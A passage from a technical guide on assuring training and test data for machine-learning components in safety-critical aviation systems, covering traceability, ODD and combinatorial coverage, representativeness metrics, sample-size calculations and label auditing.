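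The team tagged each file while preparing the data. They wrote a tool, DataTrace, that fetches the requirements from the team's database, stores the links between requirements and files, and prints a matrix with a count for every tag. Reviewers can open the files included in any count, and the team used this feature to compare a sample of images with the requirements they were meant to satisfy.

The counts are uneven: 228 images in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow, for a total of 480. But 552 images have a distance tag, so at least 72 of them have no weather tag, a difference that the paper doesn't discuss. A search for images with no links would miss these 72, because they still trace to the requirement on distance. The same kind of search would have missed batch D in the landing example if the matrix had included a row for light wind. Engineers should therefore check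 for missing tags one parameter at a time.

The larger gap was in tracing the trained networks back to the data. The developers treated their data sets as high-level requirements and the networks as low-level ones (Banks and Ashmore place the data a level lower). DO-178C then requires a trace between the two, but nobody could say which weights came from which requirement. Of the 23 Level C objectives they analysed, the developers met 14 directly and covered four more by testing the network models instead of the final code. For the other five, including this trace, they relied on the system's design. In that design, two different networks, trained on images from two different flight simulators, examine each scene, and a monitor blocks the output if they disagree.

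This is a reasonable defence against a fault in one network. It is weaker against an omission from the data requirements, because both data sets must meet the same requirements. If nobody listed low sun shining into the camera, both networks may fail together. The developers also left the qualification of DataTrace to future work, so a bug that dropped links or added false ones could go unnoticed.

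### When the data cannot match the ODD

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) started from the ODD rather than a finished data set, and built a set of images to fit it. Their intended system finds the runway in a camera image as an airliner approaches. The aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983, still a draft when they wrote, calls for tracing between the ODD and the data in both directions, so that the data cover the whole ODD and unwanted data are removed.

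They first defined a cone of approach positions with six parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the ground to the aiming point on the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

The network never receives these numbers. It receives pixels, so the engineers had to translate the ODD into properties of images, such as where the runway can appear and how large it can be. The geometry of the camera supplies the translation. In the simplest case, a runway of width $W$ at distance $d$ is about

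$$w \approx \frac{fW}{d}$$

pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length of the camera in pixels. With an assumed $f$ of 2,000, a runway 45 metres wide is about 16 pixels wide at 3 nautical miles and 97 at half a mile. A requirement on distance thus becomes a requirement on size in the image, which a script can check.

Cappi and colleagues then narrowed the ODD to runways with standard threshold stripes, approaches with only one candidate runway, and images in which the whole runway is visible. They also restricted it to clear daylight, because Google Earth Studio, which they used to generate the synthetic images, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Restricting the ODD is a legitimate way to deal with an empty row, provided that the people who decide when the aircraft may use the system know about the restriction. A later version of their generator also uses Microsoft Flight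 Simulator, which can vary weather and light, but the checks they report apply to the clear-daylight set.

Those checks showed that the training positions spanned the whole cone, but that few images showed the runway as large as it looks shortly before touchdown. The real images, which came from landing videos, had no recorded distances. Cappi and colleagues used the time left before landing instead, since airliners land at similar speeds. They left open whether the synthetic images are close enough to real ones. A synthetic image can differ from what a real camera would record even if every parameter is tagged correctly.

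### Wrong tags and unnamed conditions

People or scripts can tag data incorrectly, and these errors do the most damage in rare conditions. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 landings on dry ground and 20 on wet ground, and people choose the wrong tag 5% of the time. On average, they will tag 19 of the wet landings as wet, but also 50 of the dry ones. The matrix will then count 69 wet landings, although 50 of them were on dry ground.

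Engineers can recompute some tags, such as the airspeed band, from the sample. They cannot do this for the surface of the landing strip, because none of the detector's four sensors measures it. Somebody has to check a selection of tags against the video, and should deliberately include many from rare conditions. Simulation removes clerical mistakes, but a script can request rain that the simulator fails to draw.

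A matrix also has no rows for conditions that nobody has named. Cappi and colleagues note that a list of operating conditions could be endless, depending on the level of detail. One of their examples is the tyre marks that aircraft leave on runways, which people may use to recognise a runway without noticing that they do. A network could learn to depend on these marks and then miss a freshly surfaced runway. Cappi and colleagues suggest finding such cues with explanation methods, which estimate which parts of an image influenced a network's answer, and adding them to the list. These methods need a trained network, so the first version of the matrix is bound to be incomplete. AMLAS allows for this, since Paterson and colleagues expect developers to return to the requirements and collect more data when verification exposes conditions in which a model falls short.

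### Intent and learning

Even if the tags are correct and the list is complete, a trace shows only what the engineers meant the network to learn. The 400 landings with a failed altimeter may have little influence on the average loss if the data set also contains 100,000 ordinary landings. Borg and colleagues quote the AMLAS guidance that data alone cannot guarantee that a model meets its safety requirements, though the data must be good enough to make such a model possible.

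One of SMIRK's data requirements calls for partial views of pedestrians, and the scenarios supply them whenever someone walks into or out of the picture. In the internal tests, the network alone still missed 169 of the 778 pedestrians whose bounding box touched the edge of the image, a failure rate of 22%. It missed only 191 pedestrians in the entire test set of more than 139,000 images, so its overall success rate of 99.9% did not reveal this weakness.

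Borg and colleagues found this because they had divided the test data into slices, several of which correspond to particular requirements. Engineers can make the same comparison in a traceability matrix by adding a column for the finished network's error rate on each row's held-back samples. For the landing detector, the error rate for a failed altimeter would come from landings held back from training, and a rate of 22% would matter more than the count of 400 training samples in the next column.

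## Enough data: coverage, representativeness and quantity

A count of landings is useful only if the team knows how many are enough. Area D3 on Banks and Ashmore's list covers whether the training data are sufficient. They treat this as partly a matter of quantity, but they also want diverse inputs and single out areas with sparse data as a concern. If the team can't collect data in some weather, they suggest restricting the aircraft's use until it can. They don't say how to measure sufficiency or where to set the minimum.

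It helps to split sufficiency into four properties:

- Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, or combinations of conditions, that occurs in the data.
- Representativeness is agreement between the distribution of the data and the distribution met in use.
- Balance is evenness of the counts across classes or conditions, however often each occurs in use.
- Quantity is the number of independent examples.

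Data are sufficient for a stated use if they have as much of each property as that use requires. A data set can easily have one without another. Suppose the landing strip is wet for one landing in ten:

| Landings in the data set | Covers wet and dry | Represents the strip | Balanced | Wet landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 dry, 10 wet | Yes | Yes | No | 10 |
| 50 dry, 50 wet | Yes | No | Yes | 50 |
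| 9,000 dry, 1,000 wet | Yes | Yes | No | 1,000 |
| 10,000 dry | No | No | No | 0 |

Representative data tend to contain few dangerous cases, because they are rare in normal use. If a severe gust hits the aircraft at touchdown in one landing out of 2,000, a representative set of 1,000 landings has a 61% chance of containing none. The team can add gusty landings, which makes the set less representative but probably better for training.

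Measuring balance on each condition separately also gives little information about combinations of conditions. *PathOPEN* (2026), which presents a set of microscope images of tissue, measures balance with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every category has the same count and approaches 1 when a single category has nearly everything. The coefficients range from 0.24 for the region of the body to 0.66 for a field called "categorization". The data cover only 41 of the 104 possible combinations, which can't be worked out from the coefficients.

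Coverage analysis can also check whether the list of conditions accounts for the data. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two metrics that de Gelder and colleagues devised for self-driving cars. The first estimates how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and the second estimates how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of scenario categories. A low score on the second suggests that the catalogue is incomplete, much as an orphan batch in a traceability matrix suggests a gap.

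### Combinations of conditions

Testers of ordinary software rarely have time to try every combination of settings. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Kuhn and others, which found that interactions among a small number of components cause nearly all software failures. Testers can therefore aim to try every pair or triple of settings instead, and engineers can measure a data set in the same way, by checking which pairs or triples of values it contains.

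Each condition that can vary is a factor, and each factor has a list of values. A $t$-way combination is a choice of values for $t$ of the factors. If $\mathcal{U}^t$ is the set of all valid $t$-way combinations and $D^t$ is the set of those that occur in the data set $D$, then the $t$-way combinatorial coverage is

$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|}$$

For the landing detector, suppose there are four surfaces (grass, gravel, packed earth and sand), three kinds of weather (dry, rain and fog), two light levels (day and night) and three winds (calm, moderate and strong). This gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 complete conditions. To count the pairs, multiply the numbers of values for every two factors and add up the results:

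$$12+8+12+6+9+6=53$$

If the team flew at night only in dry weather but recorded every other combination, two pairs would be missing, night with rain and night with fog, and pair coverage would be 51 out of 53. But the data would also lack every combination of surface and wind that could have occurred with each missing pair.

| Combinations of | Possible | Present | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 factor | 12 | 12 | 100% |
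| 2 factors | 53 | 51 | 96.2% |
| 3 factors | 102 | 88 | 86.3% |
| 4 factors (complete conditions) | 72 | 48 | 66.7% |

If a safety case reported only "96.2% coverage", its readers would not know that a third of the conditions (24 of 72) have no data.

Even full pair coverage can leave most conditions empty. The twelve landings below, one in each cell, include all 53 pairs:

| | Dry | Rain | Fog |
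|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Calm, day | Moderate, night | Strong, day |
| Gravel | Moderate, night | Strong, day | Calm, night |
| Packed earth | Strong, day | Calm, night | Moderate, day |
| Sand | Calm, night | Moderate, day | Strong, night |

The other 60 conditions are absent, which helps a software tester who wants to find faults in as few runs as possible. The tester can leave them out by assuming, as *TestifAI* (2026) does explicitly, that most failures come from interactions among a small number of factors. A long record of failures supports this assumption for conventional software, but nobody has such a record for trained networks. Training also needs more than one example of each pair, so a data set of only these twelve landings would be nearly useless despite its perfect pair coverage.

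The score also depends on how engineers divide conditions into factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests of systems that answer questions about images. If the team merges weather and light into one factor with six values, such as "rain at night", the number of pairs becomes 24 + 12 + 18 = 54. The same recordings lack 14 of these pairs, so pair coverage falls from 96.2% to 74.1%. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list of factors and values, and the team should settle that list before seeing the score.

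Some combinations can't occur, and counting them makes full coverage impossible. In a small example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), constraints rule out two of 36 combinations. If the detector's team could show that fog never persists in strong wind at its strips, it could remove one pair and eight complete conditions from the count. Removing combinations is also an easy way to raise a poor score, so each removal needs a reason that a reviewer can check.

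A large data set can still be sparse, so coverage cannot be judged from the number of rows. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) studied simulation data for VerticalCAS, a neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the other aircraft's relative altitude into 100 bins, the pilot's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which gives 192,000 combinations. Their 1.97 million rows of data covered 6,455 of these, or 3.36%. Low coverage was to be expected because the simulations had been designed for another purpose.

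Stefani and colleagues then removed combinations that they considered irrelevant. With $\tau$ seconds left and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, two aircraft can come within 100 feet of each other only if their altitudes now differ by at most

$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min(1500,\;100+53.3\,\tau)\ \text{feet}$$

With ten seconds left, for example, a difference of more than 633 feet is safe. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2,001, or 2.62%. They can use the list of uncovered combinations to create new simulations.

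Removing combinations because of the altitude limit is justified, since the limit follows from how fast the aircraft can climb or descend. Removing diverging encounters is more questionable. Wrong advice to reverse direction can make a safe encounter dangerous, and nobody will find this mistake without data on diverging aircraft. An earlier simplification matters even more. Stefani and colleagues reduced the full set of 55 million combinations to 192,000 by fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice, although the network receives both as inputs. Complete coverage of the reduced set would therefore support a claim only about encounters with aircraft in level flight, and would not show whether the network handles every previous advice correctly.

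### Matching the distribution in use

Engineers measure representativeness against a target, which is the distribution they expect in use. For the detector, they might take the frequency of wet ground and strong wind from weather records for the intended strips. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) recommend real-world data as the best basis for a target, followed by reference simulations, physical reasoning and expert judgement.

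They then compare the data with the target using two measures. If $P_i$ is the target share of bin $i$ and $Q_i$ is its share in the data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D_{KL}=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

This is 0 when the distributions agree and grows quickly when the data contain little of something that is common in use. An empty bin would make it infinite, so Stefani and colleagues treat the share of an empty bin as one in a million. The other measure is Cramér's $V$, which they define for this purpose as

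$$V=\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{(Q_i-P_i)^2}{P_i}}$$

For the strip that is wet for one landing in ten and the data set with 50 wet and 50 dry landings, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and $V$ is about 1.33. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating a divergence of 0.30 to 0.50 as poor and a $V$ of 0.40 or more as a failure, so the balanced data set is poor on divergence and fails on $V$.

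Their case study uses the same kind of collision-avoidance data, and includes a system that advises pilots to turn. The data on relative heading, the angle between the two aircraft's directions, fill 95.29% of the bins but fail both measures, with a divergence of 1.16 and a $V$ of 0.56. The altitude data fill about 90% of their bins but cluster much more tightly around zero than the target, with a divergence of 1.04. However, the targets were assumptions. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters concentrate at small altitude differences, so the altitude result may be poor partly because the target was too broad.

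They had first tried the chi-squared test, a standard method that EASA's guidance mentions. It checks whether chance could explain a difference as large as the observed one. With very many samples, chance is unlikely to explain even a trivial difference, and in their data the test rejected every parameter, including one that matched its target almost perfectly. A measure of the size of the difference, such as $V$, is more useful here.

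The published values of $V$ need checking, though. For the time to closest approach in VerticalCAS, the published $V$ is 0.0013. By the formula above, the chi-squared statistic equals $nV^2$, and $n$ is at most 1.97 million, so the statistic would be at most about 3.3. With 100 bins, the test rejects only above about 123, so it would easily have accepted this parameter. The discrepancy disappears if the calculation also divided by the number of bins minus one before taking the square root. That number is the degrees of freedom, and the paper's discussion does mention dividing by them. The suggested limits don't apply to values calculated this way. By the stated formula, the distance to the other aircraft would score about 0.21, which is "moderate", instead of the published 0.02, which is "excellent".

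Stefani and colleagues also compare one parameter at a time. Suppose a tenth of real landings are in rain, a tenth are in strong wind, and the two usually come together. A data set with the right share of each would match both targets even if it had no landings in rain and strong wind together. Matching the joint distribution needs far more data, because each added parameter multiplies the number of bins.

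### Coverage without named conditions

All these measures need somebody to name the conditions first. Engineers can also look for gaps in the inputs themselves, and may find a condition that nobody thought of.

In the simplest approach, an engineer rescales each of the detector's four readings to run from 0 to 1, so that every sample is a point in a four-dimensional cube. The engineer then puts a box around each sample and counts the other samples inside it. A sample with no others in its box is an outlier, and may be a rare condition or a recording error. To find large gaps, the engineer picks a random point, grows a box around it until samples block it on all sides, and repeats this from many starting points. The largest empty box might correspond to landings with high airspeed and a hard jolt. The engineer then has to decide whether such landings can't happen or are just missing from the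 data.

The box method can miss gaps even with four readings. If the team rescales each reading by its lowest and highest recorded values, the cube ends where the data end, so a data set with no fast landings will show no gap at high speed. Rescaling by the limits in the ODD avoids this. The sides of the boxes are also parallel to the axes, so a long diagonal gap between two related readings may contain only small boxes.

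High dimensions cause a worse problem. If $n$ samples were spread evenly through a cube with $d$ dimensions, a box expected to hold $x$ of them would need sides of length

$$\ell=\left(\frac{x}{n}\right)^{1/d}$$

With 10,000 samples and a box meant to hold ten of them, $\ell$ is 0.18 for the detector's four readings. For a small image with 784 pixels, $\ell$ is 0.99, so the box spans nearly the whole range of every pixel and can't be used to find a local gap. Pixels are also poor axes because moving a runway slightly to the left changes many of them without changing anything important.

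Other geometrical measures also have weaknesses. In their review of earlier work, Stefani and colleagues describe one that draws the tightest convex surface around all the samples and ignores any hole inside it. Another puts a sphere around each sample and adds up the volumes, but its result depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100%.

For images, engineers usually measure distance in a model's feature space instead. A network turns an image into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called features, before it gives its answer. Images that the network treats alike should have similar features. To check coverage, engineers compute each new image's features and measure the distance to its nearest neighbours in the training data. A large distance suggests that the training data contain nothing similar. Engineers can also divide the feature space into regions and treat these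 like named conditions, as the CIT4DNN method does. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes how CIT4DNN generates test inputs for combinations of regions.

The weakness of this approach is that similarity depends on what the network has learned. If it has learned to ignore whether the ground is wet, wet and dry runways will have nearly the same features, and a data set with no wet runways will appear complete. Stefani and colleagues similarly note that a network may map inputs with different meanings to nearby internal positions. Engineers can reduce the risk by using a separate network for the check, but that network will miss other differences.

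Distances also become less informative as dimensions increase. Two random points in a unit cube with $d$ dimensions are about $\sqrt{d/6}$ apart on average, while the standard deviation of the distance stays near 0.24. In 1,000 dimensions the average is 12.9, so most distances differ from it by only a few per cent, and the nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than the other points. The effect is usually milder in real data, because the features are strongly related and behave as if they had fewer dimensions. Even so, a distance limit has to be set by experiment.

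### How much training data

A learning curve plots a model's error on held-back data against the number of training examples. To draw one for the detector, engineers could train networks on 100, 400 and 1,600 randomly picked landings, repeat the training at each size with several random seeds, and test all the networks on the same held-back landings. They should pick whole landings rather than individual readings, because readings taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

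Learning curves often roughly follow a power law with a floor:

$$E(n)\approx a\,n^{-b}+c$$

Here $E(n)$ is the error after training on $n$ examples, $a$ and $b$ describe how it falls, and $c$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. That remaining error might come from wrong labels, or from smooth landings that the four sensors can't distinguish from low flight. Engineers fit the formula to the errors at the training set sizes they have tried, then extend the curve to estimate how much more data they need.

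The estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the errors are 12%, 7% and 4.5%. The curve $n^{-1/2}+0.02$ fits all three exactly and always stays above 2%. A power law without a floor that passes through the last two points misses the first by about one percentage point, which random variation between networks could explain. The same three measurements are therefore compatible with reaching 2% at about 20,000 landings and with never reaching it. A trial with 6,400 landings wouldn't distinguish the two curves either, since they predict errors of 3.3% and 2.9%.

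A curve also describes only the mixture of conditions in the data. If all the landings are in dry weather, the curve will flatten as the network learns to handle dry landings, and the engineers may conclude that they have enough data when they only have enough dry landings. It is better to draw a separate curve for each important condition. It is also better to use recorded landings for the held-back data, even when most training samples are synthetic, because a curve measured on synthetic landings may show only how well the network has learned the quirks of the tool that generated them.

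### How much verification data

For verification, statistics can give an exact minimum under clear assumptions. Suppose the detector misjudges a proportion $p$ of landings, and the verifiers try it on $n$ independent landings drawn from the conditions of use. The chance that they see no failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

They want to claim that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000. If $p$ were actually 1 in 1,000 or worse, they would want at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures and making the claim wrongly. That requires $0.999^n\le 0.05$, and so

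$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2994.2$$

A run of 2,995 landings without failure therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of landings needed is three divided by the error rate. If the verifiers want to allow one failure, they have to plan for about 4,740 landings from the start. They can't extend a run of 2,995 after seeing a failure.

This result concerns the average over all conditions. If 1% of landings take place in fog at night, the run will contain about 30 of them. Thirty landings without a failure support only a claim that the error rate there is below 9.5%. A team that wants to show that the limit of 1 in 1,000 holds in each of the 72 conditions needs 72 × 2,995 = 215,640 landings, all without failure.

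Even a very good detector would fail to meet this demand. A detector with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 74% chance of passing in any one condition. Over all 215,640 landings, it would make about 22 errors on average, and the chance that it makes none is less than one in a billion. The verifiers would have to either allow some failures in each condition, which would require even more landings, or apply the strict limit only to the conditions where an error is most dangerous.

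The team also has to decide in advance what to do if a condition fails. If all 72 must pass before the aircraft may fly, a bad condition has at most a 5% chance of getting through. If the team instead drops the conditions that fail and keeps the rest, more bad conditions can get through. For example, if the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 in every condition, an average of between three and four of the 72 would pass by chance and stay in the ODD.

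The assumption of independence is the easiest one to break. A five-minute approach recorded ten times a second produces 3,000 samples, which is more than 2,995, but they all come from one landing on one strip in one wind. Synthetic landings have a similar problem, because an error in the tool that generates them can affect them all. The verifiers must also leave the detector unchanged during the run. If it fails and the developers correct it using the landings it got wrong, those landings are no longer independent evidence.

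Testing alone can't demonstrate the low rates of catastrophic failure that regulators want. By the same calculation, showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. The safety case therefore has to rely on other protections, such as a second sensor or a monitor that blocks implausible answers.

How many examples each bin needs for coverage is much less settled. Stefani and colleagues count a bin as filled once it contains one sample, and leave a statistically justified minimum to future work.

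### Whether coverage predicts failure

A high coverage score is evidence of safety only if models fail less often where coverage is good. Cody and colleagues examined this with the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on images rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and which of 25 regions the image occupies in the feature space of a separate network. An image counted as covered if each of the six pairs of its factor values occurred among the upright images.

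| Rotation | Accuracy, all 10,000 images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered | Uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 161 |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 1,683 |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 3,152 |

The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle, so missing pairs helped identify difficult cases. But coverage was poor evidence of success, and approving the network because its training data covered most of the test images would have been a serious mistake. At 90 degrees, the training data covered more than two-thirds of the images, and the network got 79% of these wrong.

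The result also depended on the choice of factors. Cody and colleagues report that without the feature-space factor they found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation hardly changes the other factors. They knew that the images would be rotated, whereas engineers choosing factors may not know what will change in service.

They also compared whole data sets, using a measure that Lanus and others had introduced. It gives the share of the $t$-way combinations in one data set that are missing from another. If $Y$ is the set of combinations in the first and $X$ the set in the second, the share is

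$$1-\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|Y|}$$

If the landing detector's test data contain all 53 pairs and its training data contain 51, then 2/53 of the test pairs, or 3.8%, are missing from the training data. In the MNIST experiment, this share showed no steady trend, staying between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of training pairs missing from the test data did track accuracy, rising from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell. This is a less natural measure, because a test image doesn't become harder when other kinds of image are absent from the test.

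Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, extended the work to six small public data sets, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three kinds of classifier and split each one's test samples into those it classified correctly and those it didn't. For each group, they calculated the share of training combinations missing from it. This share differed between the two groups in almost every case, which Cody and Freeman take as evidence that coverage can predict errors. They also tried transforming the data first to move the classes further apart. The best transformation widened the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons and narrowed it in three, all on the rice data.

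Much of this has a simpler explanation, which is the size of the groups. A small group contains fewer combinations than a large one, so it lacks more of the combinations in the training data. Classifiers usually get fewer samples wrong than right, which makes the misclassified group look less covered even if errors occur at random. Two of the paper's results fit this explanation. The difference between the groups grew with the classifier's accuracy, as it would if the misclassified group were shrinking. It was close to zero only for a decision tree on the yeast data, which was right 48% of the time and so had two groups of nearly equal size. A fair test would compare groups of equal size.

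*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026), a study of driving data, has a similar difficulty. It defined "risk slices" of street images, such as those with small pedestrians, crowds or people near vehicles, and weighted each slice by its danger. Hüger then chose 200 of 1,000 images by total weight and ran a pedestrian detector on them. The detector missed a pedestrian in a risky condition in 98.5% of these images, compared with 34.0% of 200 images chosen at random.

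This is weaker evidence that the slices predict failure than it looks, because an image counted only if it belonged to a slice, and 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to none. A random sample could therefore be expected to score at most about 37%, and its score was close to that. The detector missed a smaller share of individual pedestrians in the risky images, 87.3% against 95.5%. This may be because Hüger used the detector's own output to find small pedestrians and crowds, so images in which it detected nobody couldn't enter those slices, however many people they contained.

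Other researchers have measured coverage inside the network by counting the units, or combinations of units, that the test inputs activate. Li and colleagues found no correlation between this kind of coverage and the number of misclassified natural images. Cody and colleagues say their MNIST results refute this, but they measured named factors of the data, not unit activity, so both findings can be true. *M$^3$-Test* cites further work in which higher unit coverage did not correspond to finding more defects. Its developers therefore judge a set of tests by the failures it exposes, which is a sensible rule for data sets too.

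The evidence better supports using coverage to decide where to look for problems, though filling gaps doesn't always improve a model. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports that Lanus and others found better performance with a better-covered data set. But when Cody and colleagues retrained their network for strongly rotated digits using only uncovered images, it did not improve, and adding 50 or 100 of them to a random sample made performance worse. Performance improved when they drew the extra images from whole regions of the feature space in which some images were uncovered. If the same holds for landings, a team that lacks data on rain at night should record ordinary landings in those conditions as well as the most unusual ones, then measure the error rate there on landings held back from training.

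## Correct values, correct labels and consistency

A recorded landing helps to train or test the detector only if its readings and labels are correct. Banks and Ashmore ask for data that are syntactically and semantically correct (D4) and self-consistent (D6). A sample is syntactically correct if its format, units and ranges match the specification. It is semantically correct if its readings are what the sensors produced and its label describes the aircraft correctly. A data set is self-consistent if its samples do not contradict one another, as they would if nearly identical readings had different labels.

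A sample with a height of 12 feet, an airspeed of 48 knots and the label Landed is syntactically correct, but it is semantically wrong if the aircraft was still flying. If a broken altimeter reads 100 feet while the aircraft is on the ground, a sample with that height and the label Landed is semantically correct.

### Format, units and ranges

A schema is a written description of what each field in a file may contain. The detector's schema might require a height in feet between −5 and 500, a timestamp 0.1 seconds after the last one, and one of the four permitted labels. A script checks every sample against the schema and rejects those that break it. Banks and Ashmore think simple analysis tools can do this, and they are right for most faults.

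Range checks miss wrong values that look plausible. If one recorder stores height in metres instead of feet, it records 30 feet as 9.1, which is also a plausible height in feet. Engineers can catch this error by comparing recorders, because all the descent rates from the faulty one will be too low by a factor of about 3.3.

Images need different checks. OpenTeams' *dataeval Cleaning Tutorial* describes a package that looks for corrupted files and measures brightness, sharpness, and the size and position of each labelled box. The package treats extreme values as outliers, and the tutorial's cleaning procedure removes them. Removing outliers from safety-related data is risky because, as Snorrason, Garg and colleagues warn in *Datalab*, which describes another checking tool, some are rare but important events. Someone should therefore investigate the largest jolt in the landing data before deleting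 it.

### Three kinds of doubtful label

Suppose a reviewer doubts a sample labelled Landing. There are three possible explanations, and each has its own remedy.

| | What happened | Do people who watch the video agree? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The aircraft was at 20 feet | Yes, on a different label | Correct the label |
| Ambiguous sample | The wheels touched, the aircraft bounced, and it is in the air again | No | Tighten the definition, or record the disagreement |
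| Case the sensors cannot resolve | The aircraft touched down so gently that its readings match those of flight | Yes, on the recorded label | Give the network more information |

Reviewers need the video to tell these apart because it contains information the network never receives. Someone who looks only at the four readings may think a gentle touchdown is mislabelled and wrongly change its label to In_Air.

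A better definition can settle the bounce, for example by stating that Landing begins when any wheel first touches the ground. Other samples are themselves ambiguous, such as a photograph with a distant smudge that may be a person or a post. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) handled such cases with soft labels in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They asked at least 11 people to classify each object and recorded the share who chose each class.

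Eleven answers per object give only a rough estimate of the share of annotators who would answer yes. An earlier study of pedestrians, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), found that the 95% confidence interval for this share was 0.41 wide on average. The study then replaced "Is it a pedestrian?" with two simpler questions, whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing. With 11 answers to each, the interval narrowed to 0.29, but the work per object rose from 38 to 57 seconds.

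### Labelling twice

In double labelling, two people label the same samples separately and someone resolves their disagreements. Engineers have to compare the labels sample by sample, because two people's totals can be similar even when they labelled many samples differently. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) gives the totals for 650 X-rays. For fluid around the lungs, one reader gave the highest of three codes to 122 images and the other gave it to 114. In the final labels, 136 images had that code, so the first reader must have coded at least 14 of them lower and the second at least 22.

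The second labeller should not see the first label. Penquitt and colleagues compared the answers of people who saw a proposed class with those of people who did not. Seeing the proposed class raised that class's share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, but made no such difference for street scenes from the KITTI driving data set.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of samples on which both labellers agree, but this can be high by chance. If two people each answered In_Air for a random 95% of samples and Landed for the rest, they would agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

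$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, used kappa to compare the labels in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, with radiologists' readings of the images. For an enlarged heart, their results imply these counts:

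| | Radiologist: enlarged | Radiologist: not enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| **Data set label: enlarged** | 14 | 2 |
| **Data set label: not enlarged** | 1,066 | 1,078 |

The two sources agree on 14 + 1,078 of the 2,160 studies, so $p_o$ is 0.5056. The data set labels the heart as enlarged in 0.74% of the studies and the radiologists did so in 50%, so $p_e$ is 0.0074 × 0.5 + 0.9926 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is therefore 0.0056/0.5, or 0.011. The data set correctly labels 1.3% of the enlarged hearts.

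The reason is that a program had extracted the labels from written reports. Only 55 of the 1,066 missed cases came from reports that explicitly denied an enlarged heart. The other 1,011 came from reports that didn't mention one. These labels may accurately record what doctors wrote, but they describe the images incorrectly, and a schema check can't detect this.

The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 979 of the 1,998 studies labelled "No Finding", or nearly half. This doesn't estimate how often "No Finding" is wrong in the whole collection, because Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues built the sample so that half of all its studies showed an enlarged heart. The radiologists could also read the reports, so their labels were not fully independent.

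### How many labels to audit

A sampling plan for a label audit specifies in advance which labels to recheck, how many, and how many errors to allow. If a data requirement allows at most one wrong label in 500, finding no errors in 1,497 randomly chosen labels supports compliance with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for verification landings. A plan that allows one error needs about 2,370 labels.

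These numbers are valid only if errors are independent, and errors within one landing are not. At ten samples a second, a labeller who marks touchdown half a second late gets five consecutive samples wrong. The auditors could draw one sample from each landing, but a small team may not have 1,497 landings. Checking every label is then easier. The label normally changes only three times in a landing, so checking 200 recorded landings means looking at 600 moments of video. Synthetic landings have no video, so the auditors have to examine the rule the generative tool uses to assign their labels.

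In large data sets, auditors can find more errors by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. Suppose 2% of samples lie within a second of a label change and 10% of those are wrong, while 0.05% of the rest are wrong. The overall error rate is then about 0.25%, so auditors who checked 1,000 random samples would find two or three errors. If they instead checked 500 samples near a change and 500 from elsewhere, they would find about 50, and could still estimate the overall rate by weighting the two results by 2% and 98%. Their estimate for the other 98% of the data would be less precise, however, because 500 correct labels show only that the error rate there is below about 0.6%.

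### Confident learning

A random audit estimates how many labels are wrong but leaves most of the wrong ones in place. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a five-step method that uses a trained model to choose which labels people should recheck.

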